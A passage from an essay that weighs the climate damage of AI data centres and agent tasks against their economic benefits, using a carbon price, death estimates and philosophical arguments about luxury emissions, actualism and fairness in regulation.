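| One agent task | 60 g | $0.01 |
| Hausfather's coding agents for a year | 370 kg | $70 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre for a year | 3.5 million tonnes | $670 million |
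| The 403 large US data centres in the Harvard study for a year | 25.7 million tonnes | $4.9 billion |

(Multiplying $190 by the same quantity in short tons, 28.3 million, would wrongly give $5.4 billion.)

These amounts are small compared with what companies spend on AI. Running a kilowatt of computing for a year causes about $670 of climate damage. On the IEA's figures, the same kilowatt costs $8,700 to $10,700 a year, including electricity and a fifth of the capital cost. Charging the owner for the damage would nearly double the price of electricity but raise the total cost by only 6% to 8%. At this carbon price, the emissions affect whether a project is worthwhile only if its benefits barely exceed its other costs. If a data centre turns out to be useless, its investors waste far more money than the climate damage costs.

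The benefits are harder to measure than the spending. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. If an hour of that work is worth $20, the gain is $3 an hour, as much as the climate damage from more than 100,000 short chat answers. Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn’t inevitable* (2025) describes a professor who used AI to finish a programming project in about a tenth of the usual time. If an agent task saves someone paid $30 an hour even two seconds, the time saved is worth more than the task's climate damage.

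This evidence doesn't show how much AI is worth to society. Case studies tend to cover uses that work and leave out harm to people who lose their jobs or had their writing and art used for training. Revenue is broader evidence, and the largest AI providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, but customers also pay for uses that harm others. The test shows that someone who opposes AI because its benefits are too small needs to argue mostly about the benefits, since emissions priced at $190 a tonne are a minor part of the cost.

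### What the test leaves out

Most of the people who suffer the damage don't share in the gains. A data centre can pass the test because users in rich countries gain more money than farmers in Bangladesh lose, even though nobody compensates the farmers. The EPA's method also gives a lower dollar value to lives in poorer countries, because it bases the value on income.

The harm looks larger when counted in deaths. IFLScience reports a 2021 estimate by Daniel Bressler that every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 causes one death this century if emissions stay high. By that estimate, a year's emissions from the one-gigawatt data centre would kill about 790 people. At $190 a tonne, the climate damage comes to about $840,000 per death, while US agencies value preventing an American's death at more than $10 million. The comparison is rough because the $190 figure and the death estimate come from different models.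 But part of the gap exists because the $190 figure discounts future harm and puts a lower value on poorer people's lives.

If each death in Bressler's estimate counted as a $10 million loss, with no discounting, the deaths alone would cost about $2,250 per tonne. An agent task would then cause 14 cents of damage, which is still easy to justify. But a kilowatt of computing would cause $7,900 of damage a year, nearly as much as the chips, building and electricity cost together. Carbon would no longer be a minor part of the cost of building data centres, so the answer depends heavily on how much weight to give people who are poor or not yet born.

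The damage is also uncertain. Economists know little about how societies will cope with temperatures outside historical experience, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a social cost of more than $1,000 a tonne. At $1,000, climate damage would add a third or more to the cost of AI computing. A single central figure also doesn't show the small chance of a catastrophe, which many people would pay more than its expected cost to avoid.

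If the world kept to a fixed carbon budget, the budget would work like the European cap described earlier, and the cost of a tonne emitted by a data centre would be whatever someone else had to give up to make room for it. That could be less than $190 if a factory can switch fuels cheaply, or much more if a poor country has to delay building a power supply.

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in a 1993 paper, *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, that such trade-offs shouldn't depend on price alone. Some emissions come from meeting basic needs, such as growing rice to eat, and others from luxuries. Even if cutting the first kind is cheaper, he thought it unfair to ask poor people to give up necessities so that rich people can keep their luxuries. Most chatbot use is a luxury in this sense, though software that helps a clinic diagnose patients may not be.

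Masley distrusts arguments about need. In *toward environmental liberalism*, he points out that most of what people in rich countries do meets wants rather than needs, and that those who say nobody needs AI rarely propose to live on rice and beans. This is a good objection to treating AI as the only luxury, but it doesn't answer Shue, who wants poor people's basic needs to come before every luxury of the rich, including flights and large cars. On Shue's view, AI's emissions can be acceptable as long as rich countries cut their luxury emissions enough overall to leave room for the poor.

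### The grid that could exist and the grid that will

People who would rather fix the grid than ban AI are assuming that the grid will be fixed. Meghan Busse, an economist interviewed in KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*, isn't very worried about electricity use in the long run, because electricity is easier to make clean than steel, cement or air travel. But she says gas plants last 20 or 30 years, so building them now would delay the switch to clean electricity.

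The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a similar problem in 1986. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and nobody is better qualified. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than letting the journal ask someone else. Jackson and Pargetter thought he should decline. On their view, called actualism, a choice should be judged by what the person would actually go on to do. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do.

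Suppose a developer wants to power a data centre with a one-gigawatt gas plant for five years, then switch to clean power. On the earlier figures, the plant emits 13 million tonnes if it closes on time and 75 million if it runs for 30 years. At $190 a tonne, the damage is about $2.5 billion in the first case and $14 billion in the second. Assume that the data centre's benefits exceed its other costs by $5 billion.

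| What the developer does | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|
| Builds, then closes the gas plant after five years | +$2.5 billion |
| Doesn't build | $0 |
| Builds and runs the gas plant for 30 years | −$9 billion |

A possibilist says the developer ought to build and then close the plant. An actualist says building is wrong if the developer would in fact keep the plant running. If nobody knows what the developer would do, the expected benefit disappears once the chance of the plant staying open exceeds about one in five.

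Possibilists reasonably object that actualism seems to let people escape a duty by pointing to their own bad habits. The developer is still to blame for being unwilling to close the plant. But a regulator deciding on the permit can't rely on the developer to do what it ought to do. The regulator should consider what will actually happen, and can change that by issuing a permit that expires after five years, with a penalty large enough to make closing the plant worthwhile.

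The philosophers disagree about a person's own later choices, so when someone else controls the grid, even a possibilist has to take that party's likely behaviour as given. A company that connects to a coal-heavy grid can't justify its emissions by saying that the government ought to build wind farms. A government that approves the data centre and also sets energy policy has less excuse, because it could get the wind farms built too.

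Opponents of AI who compare an ideal ban with the present grid are as unfair as defenders who assume an ideal grid. A national moratorium that sends spare electricity to buses and heat pumps might cut emissions a good deal, but the bans that exist are mostly local and can move a data centre to a dirtier grid.

### Whether it is unfair to single out AI

In an AP-NORC poll discussed by KQED, more than 70% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, a larger share than were concerned about air travel or meat production. Busse thinks people often fear whatever is newest or easiest to imagine in a disaster film.

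Masley thinks critics who call AI's emissions wasted because they dislike AI have a deeper problem than misplaced fear. He compares them to imaginary Catholic environmentalists who propose to cut emissions by closing every other religion's places of worship, which they regard as worthless. He tries to avoid this himself, so although he considers factory farming a moral disaster, he wouldn't say that a chicken sandwich is worse for the climate because the chicken suffered. He would rather set everyone the same emissions limit, or tax carbon wherever it comes from, and let people decide what to give up.

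A carbon tax would treat AI like everything else. At $190 a tonne it would also do a lot to clean up AI's power, since about $28 was enough in the earlier example to make the owner of a simple-cycle gas plant switch to clean grid power. The tax would probably stop few data centres, because it would add little to their total cost. But the United States has no national carbon price, so such a tax isn't reducing emissions there. Governments there also already favour particular industries, for instance with tax exemptions for data centres, so refusing to treat AI differently wouldn't make existing policy neutral.

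AI's small share of total emissions isn't a good defence either. *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, an article in a student journal, argues that the harm from data centres is too small a share of the total to justify a moratorium. By that standard, nobody could justify restricting any one of a thousand equal sources, even though together they caused all the harm.

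New sources of emissions can deserve different treatment from old ones when they are easier to stop. Refusing permission for a new gas plant is less disruptive than closing an old one that homes and hospitals depend on. Data centres also need prompt attention because they caused about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, and companies are now choosing power plants that could run for decades. A regulator with limited time therefore has good reason to start with data centres.

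These reasons apply equally to an aluminium smelter or a cryptocurrency mine that needs as much power as quickly. A rule requiring every new site above 100 megawatts to bring additional clean power would mostly affect data centres today, but it wouldn't single out AI. Someone who would refuse an AI data centre but approve an equally dirty factory needs a reason besides carbon, such as the value of what the factory makes or the other harms of AI.
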